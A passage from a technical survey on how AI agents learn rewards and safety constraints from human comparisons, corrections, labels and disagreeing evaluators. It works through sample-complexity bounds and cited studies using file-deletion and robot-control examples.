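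The guarantee for the optimistic version also weakens when rewards can be large. Its bound on the total loss over T rounds grows as √T multiplied by exp(2R + R/τ), where R limits the size of the reward weights and τ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. With R = 1 and τ = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000. Chen and colleagues report that a refinement by Li and Yan (2025) avoids this exponential dependence on R/τ for a simple choice among fixed options, but its bound grows slightly faster with T, as T^0.52 for τ = 0.1.

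Pessimism favors behavior that is common in the compared runs, whether or not the constraint permits it. If almost every compared run deletes files without asking, pessimism penalizes a run that asks first because such runs are rare.

### Repeating the same comparison

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives a method for turning comparisons into numerical rewards that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use. The method records one run as a fixed reference. When the algorithm needs the reward of another run, the method checks whether all the reward functions still under consideration give it roughly the same value. If they do, it returns that value without new comparisons. Otherwise, people compare the run with the reference m times, and the method converts the share of wins into a reward gap and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

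The number of repeats is of the order of

m = d · ln(d/δ) / (κ²ε²)

where ε is the tolerated error in a run's reward. (For more general rewards, another measure of complexity replaces d.) With ten features, δ = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and gaps of at most 2, this comes to about 480,000 repeats if we ignore constants. The method needs repeats for roughly d different runs, so the total is in the millions. The factor of d appears in m because the errors from all these runs add up, so each measurement has to be more precise.

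The total number of comparisons doesn't depend on how many runs the algorithm goes through in training, even though there could be far more runs than comparisons. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally harder than learning from rewards.

Repeating a comparison helps only if the answers are independent. Someone who sees the same two runs again an hour later will probably remember her answer, so 480,000 answers from her would contain little more information than the first. Asking different people avoids this problem, but the learner then estimates an average over people who may want different things. The method also requires knowing how often people make mistakes.

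### When one option is clearly best

An agent that only has to pick the best option can use fewer comparisons. Suppose users compare two options whose rewards differ by 1, and the agent goes with the majority. Each answer is right 73% of the time, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of a wrong majority after n answers is at most e^(−0.107n). This bound falls to 0.5% after 50 answers and 0.002% after 100. If the rewards differ by 0.1, it takes about 4,300 answers to reach 0.5%.

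Chen and Tan extend this exponential rate to many options and situations with an algorithm called RL-LOW. It converts the share of wins for each compared pair into a reward gap and caps it at the largest gap possible. To estimate the gap for any other pair, it adds up measured gaps that connect the two options, with weights that minimize the noise. If each situation has a unique best action, the expected loss for large enough n is at most

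exp(−n / (C·H))

where H measures how hard the problem is. For each inferior action, the algorithm divides the noise in its estimated gap from the best action by the square of the true gap, and H is the largest result.

Halving the smallest gap can therefore quadruple the number of comparisons needed. Comparing two options indirectly also increases the number. The noise term is 1 if all n comparisons put drafts directly against logs, but 4 if half compare drafts with caches and half compare caches with logs, so the indirect method needs four times as many comparisons for the same certainty.

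Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on n/H, so no algorithm can do fundamentally better. The slower 1/√n rate of Zhu and colleagues is consistent with this because their lower bound lets the problem change with the sample size. For any n, some problem has gaps so small that n comparisons can't resolve them. For a fixed problem with a clear best option, the error eventually falls exponentially, though the learner may still have a poor idea of how much worse the other options are.

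### With or without a reward model

A developer can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, which is called direct preference optimization. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches when the reward has d_R features and the policy has d_P. Both include a penalty of strength τ for leaving a reference policy, and both lose some reward because of it. With n comparisons, the additional loss from limited data is on the order of √(d_R/n) with a reward model and d_P/(τn) without one.

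If the developer sets τ to √(d_P/n), the second expression becomes √(d_P/n), and the approach with fewer features needs fewer comparisons. With 10 reward features and 100 policy features, direct optimization needs about ten times as many comparisons for the same error. A reward model could therefore need fewer comparisons to learn a constraint, because "deleted a file without permission" can be a single reward feature, while a policy that follows the rule may need many features to recognize when permission is missing.

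The reward model loses some of this advantage if the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features. Nika and colleagues find that the reward model's error then includes a constant that more data can't remove. Direct optimization has an extra error term proportional to τ. The developer can shrink this term by reducing τ, but a smaller τ makes d_P/(τn) larger and so requires more comparisons.

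### Asking about near-ties

A learner that selects its own comparisons should skip pairs whose order is already settled. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, study a learner that has a fixed pool of pairs and must predict the preferred option in every one. Suppose it estimates the reward gap as 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. Another comparison of the second pair is more useful, because its interval includes zero and the order is still uncertain. Many earlier methods would select the first pair because its interval is wider, even though that interval lies entirely above zero.

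Their greedy method asks about the pair with the largest value of

width of the uncertainty − |estimated gap|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. In one example, d unrelated pairs all have a gap of 1, except for one with a gap of ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that looks only at width needs d/ε² labels, and the greedy method needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

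Zhao and Jun prove a general guarantee for a second, more elaborate algorithm. The main term in its label count is

ρ* = min over ways of dividing the questions, max over pairs, of (variance of the estimated gap / gap²)

multiplied by logarithms. The variance here is per label. The count depends on the actual gaps in the pool, so a pool without close pairs can take far fewer labels than the worst case.

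They also show that any method that gets every pair right with probability at least 1 − δ needs an average of at least 8κρ* · ln(1/(2.4δ)) labels. For a single pair with δ = 0.05, this lower bound is about 19 labels if the gap is 1 and 1,700 if it is 0.1. When the largest true gap is 2, 8κ is 0.84, so the main term of the guarantee is close to necessary, apart from constants and logarithms. When the largest gap is 6, 8κ is only 0.02, so the two bounds are much further apart.

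The full guarantee is far from practical because the algorithm's warm-up phase needs so many labels. For one of the paper's simulations, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula requires more than six million warm-up labels at δ = 0.05. The practical version tested there used 75. Of the 100 pairs, 60 were easy and 40 were close, and this version settled more pairs than each of five alternatives after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. The alternative that always asked about the pair with the smallest estimated gap did much worse than the others because it concentrated on the close pairs, which all tested nearly the same feature direction, and learned too little about the rest.

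Zhao and Jun tested the greedy method on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. They used a frozen language model to compute features, requested labels in batches of 50 and averaged over 50 runs. The greedy method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives. They then used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and judged the picks with two larger reward models. The average results favored the greedy method at all three labeling budgets, but some confidence intervals included zero.

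Whether near-ties are worth labeling depends on the goal. An agent that picks the worse of two options that differ by 0.1 loses only 0.1, so collecting 1,700 labels to order them may be wasteful. Zhao and Jun want a reward model that can rank all the responses, so the order of close pairs matters.

### Better is not the same as permitted

Suppose a user ranks three acts from least to most harmful: deleting a temporary file, deleting a draft and deleting her notes. Four rules fit this ranking. She may allow all three acts, forbid only the last, forbid the last two, or forbid them all. She would give the same ranking under each rule, so the learner can't find out which one she has in mind by repeating the comparisons. If her answers are noisy, the learner can use them to estimate how far apart the acts are in harm, but not which acts she forbids.

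Chen and colleagues note that adding the same amount to the reward of every response a language model could give to a prompt leaves the probability of every comparison between those responses unchanged, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. This ambiguity is harmless when the agent only needs the best response to each prompt, but with a constraint, the same shift in cost can turn every permitted response into a forbidden one.

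If people compare responses only within a prompt and nothing else connects the prompts, each prompt has its own unknown threshold. Comparisons across prompts, which the results of Zhu and colleagues also allow, can put all the acts on one scale with a single unknown threshold. If 1,000 acts are in the right order, about ten well-chosen, correct yes-or-no labels are enough to locate it. Comparisons can therefore greatly reduce the number of absolute judgments needed, but not to zero.

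Comparing an agent's run with doing nothing doesn't remove the need for labels, because a user can prefer the result of an act that the agent wasn't permitted to take. For example, a user who comes back to a tidy folder may prefer it to an untouched one and still insist that the agent should have asked. A better reference would be a run that someone has judged to be only just acceptable. Comparing another run with it would show whether that run is permitted, but someone would still have to make an absolute judgment that the reference is acceptable.

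In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) ask people which of two responses is more harmful and whether each response is safe or unsafe. They fit one cost function to both sets of answers, with positive costs for unsafe responses and negative costs for safe ones. Adding 2 to every cost would leave the predicted comparisons unchanged, but it would raise the predicted chance of an "unsafe" label for a borderline response from 50% to 88%. The labels therefore determine the threshold between safe and unsafe, which the comparisons alone cannot.

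If people take more care with labels than with comparisons, the fitted costs will be distorted, much as the rewards for documents and photos were earlier. Safe RLHF also limits only the average cost, so its constraint is soft.

The labels are most useful near the limit. If comparisons have already established the relative costs, estimating the limit with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels on borderline responses. It takes about 40,500 labels on responses with a cost of 6, because nearly everyone calls those unsafe regardless of the exact limit.

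## Corrections, direct labels and well-chosen questions

If comparisons have already ranked 1,000 acts by harm, about ten correct labels can locate the limit, because each one rules out half of the remaining positions. A learner can find a speed cap the same way. Suppose the cap lies between 0 and 100, future speeds are spread evenly over that range, and an error of ε = 1% is acceptable. If the labeled speeds are instead chosen at random, a cautious learner sets its cap at the highest speed labeled allowed. Its error exceeds ε only if none of the n labeled speeds falls within 1 unit below the true cap. The chance of this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 300 labels.

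A learner that picks the speeds itself can ask whether 50 is allowed, then ask about 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and so on. Seven answers narrow the cap's possible range to a width of 0.8. In general, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels if the speeds are random, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it bisects. Reducing ε to 0.001 takes about 3,000 random labels but only ten questions. As *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) points out, a teacher who already knows the cap needs just two examples, one speed just below the cap and one just above it.

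Bisection relies heavily on each answer. If the person has a 10% chance of getting each answer wrong, the chance that all seven are right is only 48%, and one early mistake permanently confines the search to the wrong half. The later questions are also the hardest, because they concern speeds close to the cap.

### When twenty questions are enough

The deletion rule with twenty possible conditions has 2²⁰ candidates. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to eliminate more than half of the remaining candidates, so a learner needs at least 20 questions to be sure of finding the exact rule. Twenty are also enough, because the learner can test one condition at a time. It describes a case in which every condition holds except one, such as "a backup exists", and asks whether the agent may delete the file. If the answer is no, the rule requires that condition. Each answer settles one condition, which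 halves the remaining candidates. The bound for labels on random cases was about 1,690, and it allowed a 1% error.

A teacher can often use fewer examples. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) define the teaching dimension of a set of rules as the number of labeled examples a teacher needs to single out any rule in the set, assuming the learner considers only rules consistent with the examples. For a list with r of n possible conditions, a teacher needs r + 1 examples, or n if all the conditions are on the list. If the list has three of 20 possible conditions, the teacher shows one permitted deletion in which only those three hold, which proves that the other 17 don't matter. The teacher then shows three forbidden deletions, each missing a different one of the three, which proves that all three are required.

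For other sets of rules, no question halves the candidates. Suppose a computer has 1,048,575 files, at most one of which the agent must never delete. There are again 2²⁰ candidate rules, one for each file and one for no protected file. A label on one file eliminates only one candidate, unless that file is the protected one. If no file is protected, even a teacher has to label every file to prove it.

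| True rule | Random labels enough for 1% error | Questions for the exact rule | Examples from a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speed cap | 300 | 7, to within 1% | 2, to within 1% |
| Three conditions out of twenty | 1,690 | 20 | 4 |
| No protected file among 1,048,575 | 1,690 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |

The 1,690 in the last row is of very little use, because any two of these rules disagree about at most two files. A learner could guess a rule, reach a 1% error, and still delete the one file that matters.

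Two changes make the problem much easier. If the learner knows that exactly one file is protected, a teacher can point to it, although a learner on its own might still have to ask about nearly every file. If the learner may ask about groups of files ("is there anything in this half of the drive that I must never delete?"), 20 questions are enough again. So the number of questions depends on what the learner may ask as well as on the number of candidates.

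Some rules fall between these extremes. Suppose a machine must stay between a lower and an upper limit on each of d measurements. Goldman and Kearns show that a teacher needs 2 + 2d examples to specify this rule, or eight for three measurements. A learner that asks questions can find each limit by repeatedly halving the range, but first it has to find a permitted setting. If only one setting in 1,000 is permitted, that alone may take about 1,000 questions. In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta therefore describes the number of labels with a parameter that depends on the true rule, the distribution of cases and the desired accuracy.

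Real permissions often have alternatives. A user may allow a deletion if she named the file and a backup exists, or if the agent created the file. Goldman and Kearns prove that a teacher needs at most one example per condition and one per alternative, so at most five here. The learner must already know that there are only two alternatives, though, because the teacher's examples can't rule out a third. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, proves that for rules that combine conditions freely with "and" and "or", the number of examples needed can grow exponentially even when the rule is short.

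The teaching dimension is also a lower bound on the number of questions a learner must ask to identify the rule, because a teacher could have supplied the same questions and answers as examples.

### Choosing what to demonstrate

Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to teaching a reward by demonstration. Each demonstrated step shows that the chosen action is at least as good as every alternative. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the weights, and the feasible set contains the weights that satisfy all the inequalities. Many of the inequalities are redundant, so the teacher looks for the fewest demonstrations that supply the rest.

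This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so Brown and Niekum use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the demonstration covering the most inequalities still missing. On 9-by-9 grids with eight features, it chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, and a learner trained on them picked a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An older method chose five to eight pairs, and its learner was wrong in 19% to 31% of states. That method measured progress by the volume of the remaining rewards, which drops to zero as soon as the teacher shows two equally good actions in the same state, even if much is still unknown.

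A teacher's selection gives an approximate benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 grids with ten features, a learner that asked about the states where it was least sure of the action ended up no better than one that asked at random. A learner that asked about the states where its current policy might lose the most reward came close to matching the teacher's selection. This suggests that a learner should consider how much reward a mistake could lose as well as how likely the mistake is.

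### How a correction cuts the space of constraints

Someone who corrects a robot only has to notice that it should do something differently, while a teacher has to know the rule well enough to choose examples of it. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses only the direction of each correction, such as "left" or "down", and not its size.

The robot uses model predictive control (MPC): it plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. It knows the cost J of a plan ξ for its task, but not the safety constraint, which has the form

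g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0

The features φ are known and the r weights θ are not. To keep away from the limit, the robot chooses the plan that minimizes

J(ξ) − w · ln(−g(ξ))

The second term grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit, and w > 0 sets how much distance the robot keeps.

Xie and colleagues assume that the person's corrections point, on average, in a direction that would lower this total if it were computed with her weights. They also assume that she makes corrections while the plan is still within her limits, because a correction made after a car has crashed, for example, is useless.

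Suppose the only unknown is a speed cap between 0 and 130, the task cost falls by 1 for each unit of speed, and w = 5. The best speed is then always 5 below the robot's guess of the cap. The robot first guesses 65, so it drives at 60. If the person signals "slower", the first assumption implies that her cap is at most 65, and the second implies that it is above 60. This single correction reduces the range from 130 to 5. But if her real cap is 50 and she reacts late, the robot rules out the true value and can't get it back.

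With several weights, each assumption gives a linear inequality, so a correction cuts the set of candidate weights along two flat surfaces. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set, and drive with the weights at its center.
2. When the person makes a correction, work out the two inequalities.
3. Discard all weights that violate either one.

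The first cut always passes through the current weights, because the current plan already minimizes the total under them. In the example, the cut fell at 65, the cap the robot had assumed. A cut through the center of the set removes a large piece whatever its direction, but a cut through weights near the edge may remove only a sliver.

The convergence theorem builds on a result that such a cut leaves at most a share 1 − 1/r of the volume. If the person would accept any weights within a ball of radius ρ, and her corrections satisfy the assumptions, no cut ever removes part of that ball. The volume therefore can't shrink below the ball's, and the robot must reach acceptable weights within

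K = ln(V₀ / (τᵣρʳ)) / ln(r / (r − 1))

corrections, rounded up. V₀ is the volume of the starting set, and τᵣ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in r dimensions.

For a simulated pendulum with two weights between −6 and 2 and ρ = 0.02, the formula gives 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues report 17.28, apparently because they left out the factor π. With two weights, the share 1 − 1/r is slightly too low. If the remaining set is a triangle, a cut through its center parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area instead of half, and at that rate the robot would need 19 corrections. In 50 simulated runs, it needed 11.8 ± 2.1 corrections, while a rival method that also used the size of each correction needed 240 ± 121.

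### What people taught the robots

Xie and colleagues then asked 15 people to correct robots in two simulated games, with ten trials of each. In one, a drone had to fly through a gate whose position it wasn't given. In the other, a robot arm had to reach through a narrow slot. A trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the participant gave up. The same people also taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving, in five trials each with at most 15 corrections.

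| Task | Successful trials | Corrections in a successful trial |
|---|---|---|
| Drone and gate | 89.3% | 15.7 ± 10.6 |
| Simulated arm and slot | 89.3% | 16.5 ± 6.1 |
| Real arm pouring water | 84.0% | 6.9 ± 3.3 |

These numbers are far below the theorem's bound. The drone's constraint had 20 weights, each between −80 and 100. Even with ρ = 10, the formula gives about 1,200 corrections, and with ρ = 1 about 2,100. The participants needed so few because they stopped once the drone had reached its targets six times in a row, rather than trying to identify the weights. Many different constraints would produce such flights.

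The boundary that the drone learned from the corrections matched the top edge of the gate but not the bottom edge. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone was always climbing when it arrived, and people mostly corrected it to stay below the top edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if a target is below the gate. They suggest training with more varied targets, so that people have reason to correct the drone along the whole boundary.

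Demonstrations reveal a limit only where the demonstrator would gain by crossing it. Corrections are often more useful for overseeing an agent because they reveal limits that the agent's own plans come close to. If the agent proposes to delete the backups, for example, the user can object, provided she sees the proposal before the agent carries it out.

Mistaken corrections were the main reason trials failed, because a wrong cut is permanent. Xie and colleagues propose loosening each cut slightly or filtering out suspicious corrections, but leave both to future work.

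Participants in the games could also reset the robot when it broke the limit, as a stand-in for an emergency stop. The algorithm does not use these resets, although each one is evidence that the robot has already crossed the limit and could in principle provide another cut. For comparison, Xie and colleagues adapted a method by Poletti and colleagues (2023) that learns from stop signals. In the pendulum simulation, the adapted method failed to find the right weights when the signals came far from the limit, while the cutting method stayed accurate.

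### Asking only where the answer affects the choice

The drone's users left part of the constraint unlearned by accident, but a learner that knows the reward can do this deliberately to ask fewer questions. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022), which preceded CoCoRL, studies a learner that must find the best permitted option on a fixed list. The learner knows each option's reward and can ask for a noisy measurement of any option's cost. It may ask about forbidden options too, because it tries them only in simulation.

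Suppose an agent is choosing among five plans for clearing a full drive:

| Space freed | Cost relative to the limit |
|---|---|
| 50 GB | 1 above |
| 40 GB | 0.5 above |
| 30 GB | 0.5 below |
| 20 GB | 0.01 below |
| 10 GB | 1 below |

The best permitted plan frees 30 GB. To be sure, the agent has to establish that this plan is permitted and that the two plans that free more space aren't. It doesn't need to know whether the two smaller plans are permitted, since it wouldn't choose them.

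Lindner and colleagues measure the difficulty of such a problem by

H = min over ways of dividing the questions, max over relevant options, of (variance of the estimated cost / distance from the limit²)

The variance is per question. The relevant options are those with at least as much reward as the best permitted one. With measurement noise of variance 1, a learner that succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ needs on average at least 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) · H questions. If the five plans have nothing in common, H is the sum of 1/distance² over the relevant plans, which is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. For δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 38 questions. If the agent had to classify all five plans, the 20 GB plan alone would add 10,000 to the sum, and the same formula would give about 42,000 questions.

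In the worst case, H is d/C², where d is the number of features and C is the distance from the limit to the option closest to it. This happens when every option is relevant, equally close to the limit and unrelated to the others.

A real learner doesn't know at the start which options are relevant. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), keeps a set of options that could still affect the choice. It drops an option once there is enough evidence that the option is forbidden, that it is permitted, or that some permitted option has more reward. It directs each round of questions at the remaining options and stops when none are left. Its guaranteed limit on the number of questions matches the worst-case value of H, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. In simulations, adding features irrelevant to the choice did not increase the number of questions ACOL needed,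 while asking evenly about all the options took more questions as features were added.

The guarantee still requires a lot of feedback. In a driving simulator, ACOL needed about 100,000 simulated yes-or-no verdicts on safety to choose among ready-made controllers. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 280 hours to give that many. A simpler version with narrower, hand-tuned confidence intervals found the right controller with about 1,000 verdicts, or under three hours of work. It did so in every run once the intervals were wide enough, but it had no guarantee, and a designer with a new problem wouldn't know how wide to make them.

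The saving also lasts only while the task stays the same. If the 30 GB plan becomes unavailable, the agent has to ask about the 20 GB plan after all, which is the hardest to judge.

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) considers the case where the reward is also unknown and there may be several limits. The learner can then rule out an option by showing either that it is unsafe or that it is worse than some safe option, and it should use whichever method needs less feedback.

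Suppose an agent can free up space in three ways. Clearing a cache is safe and frees a lot of space. Deleting backups frees almost as much but is clearly forbidden. Deleting old screenshots frees little and is barely over the limit. If the cache and the backups differ by only 0.01 in space freed, it would take on the order of 10,000 measurements to tell which frees more. If the screenshots are over the limit by 0.01, it would take about as many to tell whether deleting them is permitted. The agent doesn't need either answer, because a few measurements show that deleting the backups is forbidden and that deleting the screenshots frees much less space than clearing the cache.

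The bound of Camilleri and colleagues has one term for safety and one for reward. Apart from constants and logarithms, each is the largest value over all options, under the best division of the measurements, of

- safety: variance of the estimated cost / (s + v + q + ε)²
- reward: variance of the estimated difference from the best option / (v + q + ε)²

Here s is the option's distance from the nearest limit, v is how far it exceeds the limit it breaks most, and q is how far its reward falls short of the best option that is safe by a clear margin. The margin shrinks as the algorithm proceeds, but never below ε. A large v or q keeps both terms small, so the option needs few measurements. The tolerance ε applies to safety too, so the chosen option may exceed a limit by up to ε. A designer who can't accept this would have to set the limit ε lower from the start.

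### Corrections that fit none of the known features

All these methods assume that the true constraint can be built from the learner's features. Xie and colleagues' algorithm partly checks this assumption by reporting a failure if its weights drift toward the edge of their starting range, which happens when the person's weights lie outside that range. In the pendulum example, this took seven corrections. But the theorem behind the check assumes that suitable weights exist somewhere, so it doesn't cover a person who cares about something that none of the features describe.

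*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses that case. In its example, a person pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance from the table. Ordinary methods would still treat the push as evidence about the features the robot does have, so the robot would learn something she never meant.

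To address this, Bobu and colleagues model the person as Boltzmann-rational but infer β along with the weights, instead of fixing it in advance. They start with a range of possible values for β and update the probability of each after every correction. If some weights explain the corrections well, high values of β become likely. If no weights do, the corrections look random and low values become likely, so the robot learns less from those corrections.

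Suppose an agent knows only the size and age of each file. From each of ten pairs of files, the user removes one from the deletion list, always choosing the one that her colleagues also use. By chance, this is the larger file in five pairs and the newer file in five. Her choices are about 77 times as likely with β = 0 as with β = 2, whether the agent assumes she protects large, small, new or old files. If she had been protecting large files and made one mistake in ten, the best estimate of β would have been 2.2.

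A low β doesn't prove that a feature is missing, because a careless user would produce the same data. Repeating a few pairs could help distinguish these cases, since a careless user would change some of her answers.

Bobu and colleagues tested the approach only on motion planning with few features, and warn that it gets harder as the model becomes more expressive. A robot with many features can explain almost any single correction fairly well and will mistake a missing feature for slight noise. They conclude that the robot would need much more input, and more varied input, before none of its hypotheses could explain all of it. For instance, with 20 features instead of two, some combination of weights will almost always fit the user's ten choices perfectly, and the agent would be confident in a rule that has nothing to do with her colleagues.

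## When evaluators disagree

Suppose five people share a drive, and the agent asks each of them whether it may delete an old spreadsheet. Three say yes and two say no. One of the two may have pressed the wrong key. The question may have been unclear, for instance about whether a file opened last month counts as old. The two who said no may care more than the others about keeping records. Or one of them may know that an auditor has asked for the spreadsheet.

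Collecting more answers fully resolves a disagreement only if it came from a careless mistake. If the question is unclear, more answers show how people read it, but not which reading the agent should follow. If people want different things, an average of their answers may suit none of them. If only one person knows about the auditor, a majority vote would overrule that person.

### What random slips cost

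Suppose everyone has the same probability η of giving the opposite of the answer they meant, independently each time. If a share p of people would allow an act, the share who say so is

η + (1 − 2η)p

With η = 0.2, a difference of 10 percentage points between two acts shrinks to 6. The random error in a share falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so measuring the smaller difference takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, or 2.8 times as many at η = 0.2 and 11 times as many at η = 0.35. At η = 0.5 the difference shrinks to zero, and no number of labels can recover it.

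One can estimate this factor from how often people agree. If slips cause all the disagreement between two people, then (1 − 2η)² equals twice their agreement rate minus 1. The experts in GDPval agreed 71% of the time, so under this assumption the factor would be 1/0.42, or about 2.4.

For the deletion rule with twenty possible conditions, the learner now has to pick the candidate that contradicts the fewest labels. A wrong candidate can win only if slips account for at least half of the labels on which it differs from the true rule. A Chernoff bound on the probability of this shows that the following number of labels is enough:

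m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε · (1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))

With η = 0 this gives the same 1,690 labels as before. The number rises to about 8,430 (5-fold) at η = 0.2 and 36,600 (22-fold) at η = 0.35. These factors are about twice the earlier ones because a single contradiction is enough to reject a rule only when all labels are correct.

If new cases take no effort to prepare, labeling a new case is better than relabeling an old one. Taking the majority of three labels cuts a 20% error rate to 10.4%, which lowers the number of cases needed from 2.8 to 1.6 times the number needed with error-free labels. But each case then takes three labels, so the number of labels rises from 2.8 to 4.8 times the error-free number. Relabeling takes less total effort when preparing a case takes more than about 1.7 times as much effort as labeling it once, as it might if the agent has to work for an hour to produce something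 to judge.

Repeating a question is also worthwhile when one particular answer matters a lot. A learner that found a speed cap by bisection had only a 48% chance of getting seven correct answers when each was wrong 10% of the time. Asking five people each question and taking the majority raises this to 94%, but requires 35 labels instead of seven. This works only if people make mistakes independently, because repeating a question can't correct a mistake that everyone makes.

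### What pooled comparisons learn

Developers often pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward to them. Suppose four of the five people would each gain 1 if the agent deleted old file versions without asking, because it would save them a little time. The fifth sometimes needs those versions and would lose 10. The average is (4 × 1 − 10)/5 = −1.2, so an agent that maximizes average reward should ask first.

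The pooled comparisons instead favor deletion without asking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, four of the five evaluators each prefer it 73% of the time, and the fifth almost never does. Overall, 58% of the answers favor deletion, and a single reward fitted to them scores deletion 0.34 higher. More comparisons of this kind wouldn't reveal the disagreement, because five people who all preferred deletion by 0.34 would produce the same 58%.

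Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which makes little difference to most users but could badly hurt students who need the money.

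They prove that pooled training ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that people prefer an option to the alternatives. This ranking matches the ranking by average reward if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. That condition fails in the example with the old file versions, because one person has far more at stake than the others. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that the standard approach can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

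Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average reward from such comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to any model in which the probability of a choice varies continuously with the reward gap.

The pooled ranking also depends on the mix of alternatives people see. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three options. The options are worth 6, 1 and 4 to one group and 3, 9 and 4 to the other, so the second option has the highest average. Pooled training ranks the second option above the first when the third makes up 2% of the alternatives, but below the first when the third makes up 4%. This happens even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys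 and found that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the pooled ranking for 20% of the questions.

Another weakness of Borda count is that people can gain by answering dishonestly. Someone who wants the agent to ask first could rank the closest competing option below options they like even less.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimated a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some people compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

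However, the estimated distributions depend heavily on the assumed model. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of standard statistical methods can't reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary between people from anonymous comparisons.

### Linking answers to people

Knowing which answers came from the same person can reveal groups that anonymous comparisons hide. Suppose everyone at two companies would rather have the agent delete caches or logs than drafts or notes, but people disagree within each pair:

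| | Half of the users prefer | The other half prefer |
|---|---|---|
| First company | Caches over logs, drafts over notes | Logs over caches, notes over drafts |
| Second company | Caches over logs, notes over drafts | Logs over caches, drafts over notes |

*MoPLEx* (2026) shows with an example of this form that rankings of two or three options can look identical in both populations. A ranking of all four distinguishes the populations because it links each person's choice between caches and logs to the same person's choice between drafts and notes. Asking each person both questions and keeping the answers together would also distinguish the populations. More generally, the paper notes that rankings of up to 2k − 1 options can fail to separate k types of people. In its simulations, pairwise comparisons were no better than guessing at separating three or four types.

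How much people must rank also depends on what the learner assumes. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for three-way preferences instead of binary ones. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes a result showing that pairwise comparisons can be enough. If there are exactly two types of people, each type follows the Bradley-Terry model, and people compare every pair among at least five options, then both types can be identified from the data except in rare special cases. Real users may not divide neatly into two types.

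Shirali and colleagues show how to recover the average reward when one person of each type answers every question. The learner keeps only the unanimous answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses the first option rather than the second are

exp(sum of everyone's reward gaps)

For the five people with the old file versions, the gaps add up to −6, so the odds are e⁻⁶, or about 1 to 400. The learner can take the logarithm and divide by five to get the correct average of −1.2. But these five would agree in only about one panel in 190, so the learner discards more than 99% of their answers.

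Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of user, any method that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the best one has to ignore the panels that disagree. They also tested unanimous panels on a language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Using these panels raised the policy's agreement with the average reward from 67% to 72%. They kept drawing simulated answers until the panel agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

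A less demanding approach uses pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people vary, then adjusts the pooled model. This approximation works best when people differ only moderately. For the five people here, it would predict a 116% chance of choosing deletion, which is impossible.

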